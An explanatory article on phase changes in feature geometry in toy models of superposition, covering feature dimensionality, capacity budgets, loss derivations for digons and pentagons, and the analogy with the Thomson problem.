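# Phase changes in feature geometry in toy models of superposition

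## The toy model and how its feature geometry is measured

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a dog's ear". In superposition, the representations of the features overlap, and in small networks they do so in regular patterns, such as pairs of features at opposite ends of a line, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. When the training data change, one pattern can abruptly replace another, which researchers call a "phase change", a term from physics. Most of what they know about these changes traces back to one very small model, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic to find out whether superposition happens (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

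### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption, every feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and the activations are a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists many later cases, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the activation of that feature steered the model's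 text towards the bridge.

The assumption has limits. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Whether the assumption holds also depends on what one counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple readouts that researchers fit to the network's activations) were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at classifying stones as black or white. Probes fit to the same network reached 99 per cent when they classified stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

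If this assumption holds, a space of $m$ dimensions can represent only $m$ features along directions at right angles to one another. It can represent far more, a number that grows exponentially with $m$, if the angles need only be close to right angles. The features then interfere, because when one is active, the readouts of its neighbours pick up a false signal. How much this interference matters depends on how often features are active together. Features such as a reference to Martin Luther King in a text or a dog's head in an image are rarely active. If features are that rare, two are even less likely to be active together, and representing more features may be worth the occasional error.

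### The model

In a real network nobody knows the true list of features, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data, where the features are known. Each input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, and feature $i$ is the coordinate $x_i$. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The density $p = 1 - S$ is the probability that the feature is active. The features are independent unless an experiment links them.

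The network squeezes $x$ into a smaller number $m$ of hidden dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one column per feature. Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden space, so that $h$ is exactly the weighted sum of directions described above. For the way back, the model uses the same matrix transposed, which removes any doubt about which direction "really" belongs to a feature. Then comes a bias $b$, a constant for each output, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out for a single feature, the model's readout is

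$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The term with $x_i$ is the signal and the sum is interference. For a feature that the model does not store, a positive bias sets the output to the feature's average value, $p/2$. For a stored feature, a slightly negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU removes them.

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance $I_i$:

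$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

### Why the ReLU matters

Remove the ReLU and superposition no longer pays. Adapting an older analysis of linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version, up to a constant factor, as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, whatever the sign of the overlap. Take two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both at full length in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$, brings the first sum to zero, but each feature's interference with the other adds 1, so the loss is 2. Shorter, overlapping directions can match the loss of 1 but can't go below it. More generally, $W^T W$ has rank at most $m$,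 and for equal importances no matrix of that rank can bring the loss below $n - m$, which the model reaches by keeping $m$ features at right angles. When importances differ, it keeps the $m$ most important features, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance. Sparsity doesn't change this if the features are independent and equally sparse and the bias is the best one, because it then only changes the variance of the inputs, which multiplies both sums by the same factor.

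With the ReLU back in place, $W = [1, -1]$ reconstructs the input exactly unless both features are active. The hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, because the ReLU sets the negative false signal in the second readout to zero. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong.

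*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the ReLU readout with the best linear readout of the same hidden value, for features that are either on or off. The ReLU readout explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, where $p$ is the feature density, or about 95 per cent at a density of 0.05. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. Mediocre performance from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, since a slightly different readout might recover it almost perfectly.

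### Five features in two dimensions

For their first demonstration, Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions, so the columns of $W$ can be drawn as arrows in a plane. They then varied the sparsity.

With dense data, where every feature is active on every input, the model behaves like its linear counterpart. The two most important features each get their own dimension, at right angles, and the other three are not represented. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important features form a cross made of two digons, or antipodal pairs, each with two features pointing in opposite directions. The least important feature is still absent. At 90 per cent sparsity, all five features are represented, and their directions form a pentagon.

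In the cross, a single active feature causes no positive interference. The ReLU removes the negative interference within its digon, and there is no interference between the two digons. Five features in a plane cannot avoid positive interference, because at least two of their arrows must be 72 degrees apart or less, and arrows less than 90 degrees apart interfere positively. In a regular pentagon with arrows of unit length, a feature active at 1 adds a false signal of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and of −0.81 to each of the two features opposite. The ReLU removes the −0.81. The model needs a negative bias to remove the 0.31, and then somewhat longer arrows to make up for what the bias subtracts from true signals.

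That is a drawback, but the others shrink quickly as sparsity increases. The share of inputs with two or more of the five features active at once falls from about 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity to about 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic superposition results from a draft of the paper, without its code, so a bug in one laboratory's software is unlikely to explain them. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far the results carry over to large networks.

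### Measuring a shape

Arrows in a plane are easy to look at. With thirty hidden dimensions one needs numbers.

The simplest measure is the length $\|W_i\|$, which is near 1 when the model represents feature $i$ fully and near 0 when the model does not represent it.

The Gram matrix $W^T W$ contains the dot products between all feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of those directions, and each off-diagonal entry is the interference between two features. If a model dedicates its dimensions to the most important features, the matrix has ones on the diagonal for those features and zeros everywhere else. A digon appears as a pair of off-diagonal entries equal to −1.

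Feature dimensionality condenses one row of this table into a single number, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. Let $u_i$ be the arrow $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. Then

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (u_i \cdot W_k)^2}.$$

The numerator of $D_i$ measures how strongly the model represents feature $i$. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all features, including $i$ itself, onto feature $i$'s direction, so it measures how crowded that direction is. In a digon of unit length, feature $i$ contributes 1 to the denominator and its opposite contributes $(-1)^2 = 1$. Every other feature is at right angles and contributes nothing, so $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$, which means the two features share one dimension equally.

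| Place of the feature | Dot products with the other features | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | all 0 | 1 |
| Digon | −1 once, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |
| Regular pentagon | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 2/5 |
| Not represented | all 0, and its own length is 0 | 0 |

In each of the three idealised arrangements, the dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had noticed such sums in practice when features were, as they put it, packed efficiently. Fred Zhang explained why in a comment published with the paper. When the directions are evenly spread, $D_i$ equals the leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra, and leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix. In general, the sum is at most $m$, a bound that Shi and colleagues give for the same quantity, which they call "feature capacity".

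$D_i$ has to be read together with the length of the feature vector, because $D_i$ alone does not show whether the model represents a feature. If all the feature vectors in a pentagon shrink to a hundredth of their length, every $D_i$ is still 2/5, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. A feature can also have a low $D_i$ and still be represented. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of feature-extraction methods, describes a toy model with 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99 per cent sparsity. Every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, below the audit's cut-off of 0.1 for a feature that the model might have dropped. But the mean squared length was about 1.40, so the model represented all of them, each overlapping slightly with many others.

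### What a rotation leaves alone

Rotating or reflecting the whole hidden space replaces $W$ with $OW$ for some orthogonal matrix $O$. This changes every feature direction, but the model's output for each input stays the same, because it depends on $W$ only through $W^T W$, and $(OW)^T(OW) = W^T W$. Neither the data nor the loss favours one orientation over another, so two training runs can end in the same pentagon turned by different angles.

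Learning that the angle between features 3 and 5 went from 180 to 144 degrees therefore tells us something about the model's behaviour, while learning only that the direction of feature 3 moved by 40 degrees does not. For this reason, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, treat shapes that differ only by a rotation as the same shape. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general rule that a quantity is a property of the parameterisation, not of the model, if it changes under a change of coordinates that preserves the function the network computes.

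Rotating the toy model's hidden space leaves its behaviour unchanged and preserves both lengths and angles, so both can be used to describe its feature geometry. In networks where separate weights write to a layer and read from it, one can stretch the layer's space with one set of weights and undo the stretch with the other. This can change even the angles between features without changing the network's behaviour.

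### Two meanings of "phase change"

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely, for any "discontinuous change" in the arrangement that gives the lowest loss. Physicists usually use the term more strictly, for a true discontinuity that appears only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite sample of matter, measurable quantities vary smoothly with temperature, even if the change is steep.

A model with two features and one dimension is far from that limit, but its best arrangement of features can still change abruptly. Each arrangement has its own loss, which varies smoothly as the data become sparser. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest loss, so it switches at the point where two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, another term borrowed from physics. Training does not always find the best arrangement, however. With two hidden dimensions,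 the researchers found the optimisation hard enough that they had to fit each model several times and keep the best fit to get clean results.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, study phase transitions in the physicist's sense, using the same toy model with 10,000 features. They track the fraction of features that the model represents, which serves as the order parameter, a single number that distinguishes the phases. As they add hidden dimensions, this fraction climbs to 1 and stays there. The transition is continuous, meaning that the fraction reaches 1 without a jump, and it is strictly sharp only in the limit of large size. A phase transition in this sense therefore doesn't require a jump, and a jump in a small model doesn't depend on the large-size limit.

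A feature may belong to a digon at 80 per cent sparsity and a pentagon at 90 per cent. The model represents it at both levels, but different features interfere with it, and its readout is wrong on different inputs. This raises the question of whether the model's encoding of that feature has changed, or only the arrangement of the features around it.

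## How sparsity and importance decide whether a feature is dropped, shared or given its own dimension

In the toy model, training can drop a feature, represent it along a direction that overlaps with others, or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues explain the outcome as a balance between feature benefit (how much reconstructing the feature reduces the loss) and the interference the feature causes in other readouts. Sparsity and importance determine which of the two is larger.

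### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

The two forces are easiest to see if one separates inputs by how many features are active. With $n$ independent features of density $p$, the loss splits into

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2} L_2 + \dots + p^n L_n,$$

where $L_k$ adds up the average losses for every possible choice of $k$ active features. For a fixed number of features, the first two terms dominate as the data become very sparse.

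When no feature is active, every output should be zero, so $L_0 = \sum_i I_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2$, which only penalises positive biases. The term for a single active feature is more informative:

$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 I_i\big(x - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 x + b_i)\big)^2 dx + \sum_{i \neq j} \int_0^1 I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j\, x + b_j)^2 dx.$$

The first sum is the feature benefit part, which is zero when every feature has a direction of length 1 and no bias. The second sum is interference. When only feature $i$ is active, readout $j$ should be zero but receives $W_i \cdot W_j\, x$.

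The sign of the dot product matters, unlike in the linear model, because the ReLU acts before the squaring. If the dot product is negative and the bias is not positive, the ReLU returns zero, so negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also eliminate the loss from small positive interference, but it raises the first sum.

When two features are active, negative interference is no longer harmless, because it subtracts from a real signal. This adds to $L_2$ and the later terms. Whether those terms matter depends on $n$ as well as $p$. For example, with 400 features at a density of 0.05, an average input has 20 active features. Elhage and colleagues point out that features in the toy model often interfere with only a few others, so several false signals are less likely to add up in the same readout.

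### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows all three outcomes has two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature has importance 1, and the second, "extra" feature has importance $I$. Elhage and colleagues compare three sets of weights: $W = [1, 0]$ drops the extra feature, $W = [0, 1]$ drops the first one, and $W = [1, -1]$ stores both as a digon. The author calculated the losses below, assuming active values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

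Take $W = [1, 0]$. The model reconstructs the first feature perfectly. Its readout of the extra feature is a constant, and the best constant is the feature's mean, $p/2$. The remaining error is the variance of the feature. Since $x^2$ averages $1/3$ when the feature is active, this variance is $p/3 - p^2/4$, and the loss is

$$L_{[1,0]} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

For $W = [0, 1]$, the same argument gives $p/3 - p^2/4$, without the factor $I$.

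The digon with zero bias makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. If $x_1 > x_2$, the outputs are $x_1 - x_2$ and 0, so both errors equal $x_2$, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages $\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 1/6$, so

$$L_{[1,-1]} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}.$$

To leading order in the feature density $p$, dropping a feature adds a loss proportional to $p$, while sharing a dimension adds a loss proportional to $p^2$. Halving the density halves the loss from dropping and quarters the loss from sharing, which is why the digon tends to have the lower loss on sparse data.

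Setting $L_{[1,0]}$ equal to $L_{[1,-1]}$ gives the importance at which sharing overtakes dropping the extra feature:

$$I = \frac{p}{2 - 2.5p}.$$

The digon has a higher loss than $W = [0, 1]$ once $I$ exceeds the reciprocal of this value. The extra feature is then important enough that it is better to give it the whole dimension.

| Density $p$ | Importances $I$ at which the digon has the lowest loss |
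|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 to 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 to 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.57 (4/7) | only 1 |

Two equally important features therefore share the dimension when the density is below $4/7$ (about 0.57). Above that density, the digon never has the lowest loss of the three options, so the model should keep whichever feature is more important.

A crossing of this kind makes the change first-order. At $p = 0.2$, the two losses cross at $I = 0.133$. The lowest loss is $0.0567\,I$ just below that point and $0.0067\,(1 + I)$ just above it. The two expressions agree at the crossing, so the loss is continuous, but its slope drops from 0.0567 to 0.0067. Physicists call a transition first-order when the first derivative of the relevant energy is discontinuous, and here the loss corresponds to that energy. The best weights also jump at the crossing, where the length of the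 extra feature's direction goes from 0 to 1. A similar crossing explains why a pentagon collapses into two digons when one of its features becomes much rarer.

The threshold of 0.57 depends on the details of the data. Shi and colleagues work through the same example with features that are either 0 or 1 and a model that outputs 0 for the dropped feature. Dropping then adds $p$ to the loss and sharing adds $2p^2$, so equally important features share a dimension when their density is below 1/2. If the model instead outputs the dropped feature's mean, the threshold falls to 1/3 (author's calculation).

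### Does the jump survive when the weights can vary?

The three candidates fix each weight at 0, 1 or −1, but trained weights can take any value in between. A small positive bias, for instance, reduces the digon's error on inputs where both features are active, and moves the threshold for equal features from 0.57 to about 0.63 (author's calculation).

For very sparse data, one can let the second weight vary freely and check whether the jump is still there (again the author's calculation). Set $W = [1, -w]$ and $I = cp$, since the crossing lies at an importance proportional to $p$. To leading order, the loss is

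$$L \approx p^2\left[\frac{c\,(1-w^2)^2}{3} + \frac{w^2}{3} - \frac{w^3}{6}\right].$$

The first term is the loss from reconstructing the extra feature too weakly. The other two are the added loss from reconstructing the first feature less accurately when both are active. While $c$ is below about 0.43, $w = 0$ gives the lowest loss. At $c \approx 0.43$, a separate minimum at $w \approx 0.59$ becomes the lower one, and from there $w$ rises smoothly towards 1 as $c$ grows. So the extra feature still appears suddenly, but at a little over half of its full length, and the full digon forms gradually after that.

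In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for two features in one dimension, for all weights but without a bias. He found some of the same solutions and a new one, which he called the "confused feature" regime. In this regime, which occurs when both features are important and not very sparse, the two weights have the same sign and are each about $1/\sqrt{2}$, so both outputs are roughly the average of the two features.

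This odd-looking solution arises because the model has no bias. For equal features, outputting the average gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as dropping one feature and using a bias to output its mean. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of $p/3$, so averaging is better (author's calculation).

McGrath also found that between two of the regimes, the minimum moves smoothly through weight space as sparsity changes, which he gives as the reason the phase diagram is blurry where its three regions meet. The change between the digon and the confused-feature solution, however, appears to be discontinuous. First-order change therefore describes the three fixed candidates exactly but the full model only partly.

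### What trained models do

Elhage and colleagues varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1.0 to 0.01 to see which solutions training produces. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the results as a grid, colouring each point by the length of the extra feature's direction and by how much the other feature overlapped with it.

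The resulting phase diagram has the three expected regions. As the extra feature's importance increases, it goes from being dropped to having its own dimension, but with sparse data it is shared at intermediate importance. By the formula above, it should be shared across the whole range of importances once the density falls below 0.16. Both the trained and theoretical diagrams show abrupt changes in the extra feature's length and overlap.

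Training can still miss the best solution. McGrath noted that near a transition, training can reach the lowest minimum from far fewer starting points than a worse one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* documents a different problem, caused by very sparse data. Its first sweep included models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, which do not need superposition because every feature can have its own dimension. Yet about 8 per cent of features appeared to be in superposition at 95 per cent sparsity, and about 82 per cent at 99 per cent. Each feature was active in so few training batches that the models had not finished learning. If a phase diagram uses the same number of training steps everywhere, its sparsest corner can therefore show superposition that longer training would remove.

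The outcome also depends on whether training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* does not use it, but the blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds it to the case of two features in one dimension. The digon has two nonzero weights, so it incurs twice the penalty of either alternative, and its region of the phase diagram shrinks as the penalty grows. At high sparsity, the network stores neither feature, because the benefit of storing a feature falls in proportion to its density while the penalty on its weight stays the same.

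Architecture can also blur the boundaries. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) draws similar diagrams for mixture-of-experts models, which split a layer into several smaller networks (experts) and send each input to only some of them. In one of the architectures it tests, a clear phase change appears only at sparsities between 0.5 and 0.7, and even there the regions are mixed.

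### Three features in two dimensions

With two features and one dimension, the extra feature can only get its own dimension if the model drops the other feature. Adding a third feature and a second dimension removes this restriction. Feature 3 is now the extra one, with importance $I$, and the other two have importance 1. Elhage and colleagues compare four solutions, which they label by the input direction that $W$ maps to zero. For example, if $W$ maps $[0, 1, 1]$ to zero, $W_2 = -W_3$, so features 2 and 3 form a digon. The losses in the table follow from the two-feature calculation and are also the author's own.

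| $W$ ignores | Extra feature | Other two features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,0,1]$ | dropped | a dimension each | $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$ |
| $[1,0,0]$ | own dimension | one dropped, one with its own dimension | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| $[0,1,1]$ | digon with one of the others | the remaining one has its own dimension | $p^2(1+I)/6$ |
| $[1,1,0]$ | own dimension | digon | $p^2/3$ |

Below a density of 0.57, the extra feature now passes through all three states as $I$ increases, and the model keeps the other two features throughout. The extra feature is dropped while $I$ is below $p/(2 - 2.5p)$, as before, then shares a dimension until $I = 1$. Above $I = 1$, the extra feature has its own dimension and the two less important features form the digon.

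At $I = 1$ the model already represents the extra feature, unlike at the jump where the feature first appears. The feature has length 1 on both sides of $I = 1$, but its dimensionality $D_i$ jumps from 1/2 to 1. Before this jump, its readout is wrong whenever its partner in the digon is active at the same time, and afterwards it is always right.

The comparison leaves out one obvious arrangement, a triangle in which all three features overlap. For equally important features, a triangle with arrows of length 1 and zero bias has a loss of $p^2(3+p)/8$, slightly more than the $p^2/3$ of a digon plus a dedicated dimension (author's calculation). Leaving it out therefore makes little difference here, though shorter arrows or a different bias could narrow the gap.

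### Capacity as a budget

Comparing candidates one by one becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

which is the feature dimensionality $D_i$ with numerator and denominator both multiplied by $\|W_i\|^2$. Each capacity therefore lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most $m$.

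Their proof of this limit uses the Gram matrix $W^TW$. $C_i$ is the squared cosine of the angle between row $i$ of that matrix and the $i$-th coordinate axis of $n$-dimensional space. All the rows lie in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions, so $C_i$ can't be larger than the squared length of the projection of that axis's unit vector onto the subspace. Over all $n$ axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace.

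If more capacity always lowers the loss, the best solution uses all the available capacity. It divides capacity among features that share dimensions so that a small increase for any of them would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets no capacity if even its first small increase would reduce the loss by less than this amount, and a full dimension if its last small increase still reduces the loss by more. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity reduces the loss more than the previous one, splitting a dimension is wasteful, and every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

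To calculate where these cases occur, Scherlis and colleagues use a different toy model. Its task is to compute a single number, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where the coefficient $v_i$ plays the role of importance. The model squares each of its $m$ hidden values, adds the squares together and adds a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected loss with the best bias is

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i \big(\|W_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

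The first sum is feature benefit and the second is interference. $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability $p$, with values spread evenly around zero, has $k = 9/(5p)$. Higher kurtosis favours sharing because it increases the weight of feature benefit without changing interference.

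In this model, the interference sum depends on the directions only through the capacities and lengths, so the optimum has an exact formula. For $k > 3$,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The number $\lambda$ is the same for all features, and one finds it by requiring the capacities to add up to $m$. This gives the boundaries:

- The model ignores feature $i$ if $v_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$.
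- Feature $i$ shares dimensions if $v_i$ lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$.
- Feature $i$ gets its own dimension if $v_i > \lambda$.

When the kurtosis $k$ is at most 3, there are no diminishing returns, and the $m$ features with the largest coefficients take one dimension each. For features with evenly spread values, this happens at densities of 0.6 and above. This threshold is close to the ReLU model's 0.57, but Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold applies only to this particular loss and to centred, independent features. The ReLU model's features are never negative, so they aren't centred.

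Now let one feature have coefficient $V$ and all the others 1. The model ignores that feature up to the first of these values and gives it a full dimension from the second:

$$V_{\text{ignored}} = \frac{2(n-1)}{(k-3)m + 2(n-1)}, \qquad V_{\text{dedicated}} = \frac{(k-1)(n-1)}{(k-3)(m-1) + 2(n-1)}.$$

With six features in three dimensions at a density of 0.2, $k = 9$. The model ignores the feature up to $V = 0.36$ and gives it a full dimension from $V = 1.82$. Between these values, its capacity rises continuously, from 0.20 at $V = 0.6$ to 0.50 at $V = 1$ and 0.76 at $V = 1.4$ (author's calculation from the formula). The two boundaries meet only at $k = 3$, where the feature switches directly from ignored to dedicated at $V = 1$. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a physical system in which a line of first-order jumps ends at a critical point, beyond which change is continuous.

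### Why capacity is continuous in one model and sticks at one half in the other

The squaring does not seem to be the reason for the smooth change, because Scherlis and colleagues' phase diagram kept its general shape when they replaced the squaring with a ReLU or with a GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The key difference between the two models is what they have to output. Scherlis and colleagues' model only has to match the sum of its nonlinear outputs to the target, while Elhage and colleagues' model has to reconstruct every feature separately. In the phase diagram for Elhage and colleagues' model, a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the feature is in a digon.

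A model's output is linked to its geometry through the lengths of its feature vectors. When a model uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks that don't interfere with one another, and within each block the squared length of a feature's vector is proportional to the feature's capacity. The summed model puts all its shared features into one large block, which can divide capacity in any proportion. A feature with little capacity then has a short vector, which suits this model's loss.

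It doesn't suit a model that must reconstruct each feature at full size, because the first sum in $L_1$ penalises a represented feature whose arrow is too short, however little capacity the feature has. Small blocks avoid this problem because each can have its own scale, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number of dimensions. In a digon, two arrows of equal length share one dimension, so each feature gets a capacity of 1/2, and moderate changes in importance don't change that share. Scherlis and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. It fits their finding that, with six features in three dimensions, the reconstructing model keeps a feature in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other.

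## Which shapes form when all features are alike

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions to see which shapes the features form. Within each model, the features were independent, equally important and equally sparse. Only the level of sparsity varied between models.

The number of features makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features that the model represents.

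### Two plateaus

Elhage and colleagues started with an average. Since a represented feature has a squared length near 1, the sum of all squared lengths, written $\|W\|_F^2$, is roughly the number of represented features. The ratio

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

is then the number of dimensions per represented feature.

On dense data, $D^*$ is 1. As the data become sparser and more features fit in, $D^*$ falls unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. The plateau at 1/2 spans a wide range of sparsities. There the features form digons, so the 30 dimensions hold 60 features.

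A standard result in geometry helps explain why the curve stops there. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ vectors can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and the only way to fit that many is to use $m$ digons at right angles to one another. Positive interference from a single active feature is therefore avoidable with up to 60 features, but not with more.

The move in $D^*$ from 1 to 1/2 follows from the two-feature case. With arrows of length 1 and no bias, digons are better than dedicated dimensions below a density of 4/7, for any number of dimensions. Triangles, which would put $D^*$ at 2/3, are never the best arrangement under these assumptions, because they are better than dedicated dimensions only below a density of 0.49, where digons are better still (author's calculation). Trained models do contain some triangles, presumably because arrow lengths and biases can vary or because training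 stops at a slightly suboptimal solution.

### The fractions for single features

Averaging dimensionality across features hides most of the structure. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality $D_i$ of each feature separately, the points clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ | Dot products with the others, for arrows of length 1 | Features that fit in 30 dimensions |
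|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 three times | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 twice | 45 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 once | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33 twice, 0.14 twice, −0.33 once, −0.80 twice | 80 |
| Not represented | – | – | 0 | – | – |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. There is no cluster at 1, where each feature would have its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues believe there would be one if dense data gave the model a reason to align its dimensions with individual features. But on dense data, any other set of perpendicular directions works just as well, so the model dedicates its dimensions to arbitrary mixtures of features.

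The value for a regular $k$-gon takes one line to derive. Let its arrows have length $\ell$ and project all of them onto one arrow's direction. The squared projections add up to

$$\ell^2 \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \cos^2\frac{2\pi j}{k} = \ell^2 \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{1 + \cos(4\pi j/k)}{2} = \frac{k\,\ell^2}{2}.$$

For $k \geq 3$ the cosines sum to zero, because the doubled angles are also spread evenly around the circle. Dividing $\ell^2$ by this sum gives $D_i = 2/k$ for any length $\ell$. For a square this is 1/2, the same as for a digon, because a square consists of two digons at right angles.

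The shapes in the upper half of the table, down to the digon, are simplices, which have one more corner than they have dimensions. All the dot products between their arrows are negative, so they cause no positive interference. However, the arrows of a simplex add up to zero, so if all its features are active at the same value, the hidden activations are the same as for an empty input. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can then tell the two inputs apart. This matters little for equally important, sparse features, because all of them are rarely active together.

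Elhage and colleagues compare the clusters to the many crystal structures of ice. A feature in superposition can be in one of several distinct states, and it can jump between them as sparsity changes. Such a jump may not show in the average across features, because a model with 30 dimensions can change its mix of shapes a few features at a time.

### Charges on a sphere

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another settle on the surface of a sphere. Four charges form a tetrahedron and eight form a square antiprism.

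The likeness has a mathematical basis. Suppose a fixed number of features have length 1, the rest have length 0, and all biases are zero. For inputs with one active feature, the loss from reconstructing that feature is then constant, and only interference can vary. In the exact formula that Chen and colleagues derived for such inputs, it is proportional to

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \max(0,\, W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

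Training therefore spreads points over a sphere to minimise an energy, as in the Thomson problem, though with a different energy function.

This energy also differs between the antiprism and the cube, which have the same $D_i$ of 3/8. In a cube of unit vectors, each feature has three neighbours with a dot product of 1/3, so its squared positive interference adds up to 0.33. Twisting the top face to form the antiprism lowers the sum to 0.26 (author's calculation).

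The analogy with the Thomson problem breaks down when two arrows are at least 90 degrees apart, because their energy is then zero, while electric charges repel at any distance. Three charges on a circle have to form a triangle, but three features in a plane have the same energy whether they form a triangle or a digon with a third arrow at right angles to it. This energy leaves out inputs with several active features, and only those inputs can favour one arrangement over the other. The Thomson problem also fixes the number of charges and their distance from the centre, whereas training determines how many features the model represents, how long their arrows are and what biases they have.

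The sphere in the experiment is 30-dimensional, so it's odd that solutions from ordinary space appear at all.

### Blocks at right angles

Elhage and colleagues suggest that the high-dimensional solutions are built from low-dimensional ones. Geometers call this construction a tegum product, in which two shapes share a centre but lie in subspaces at right angles to each other.

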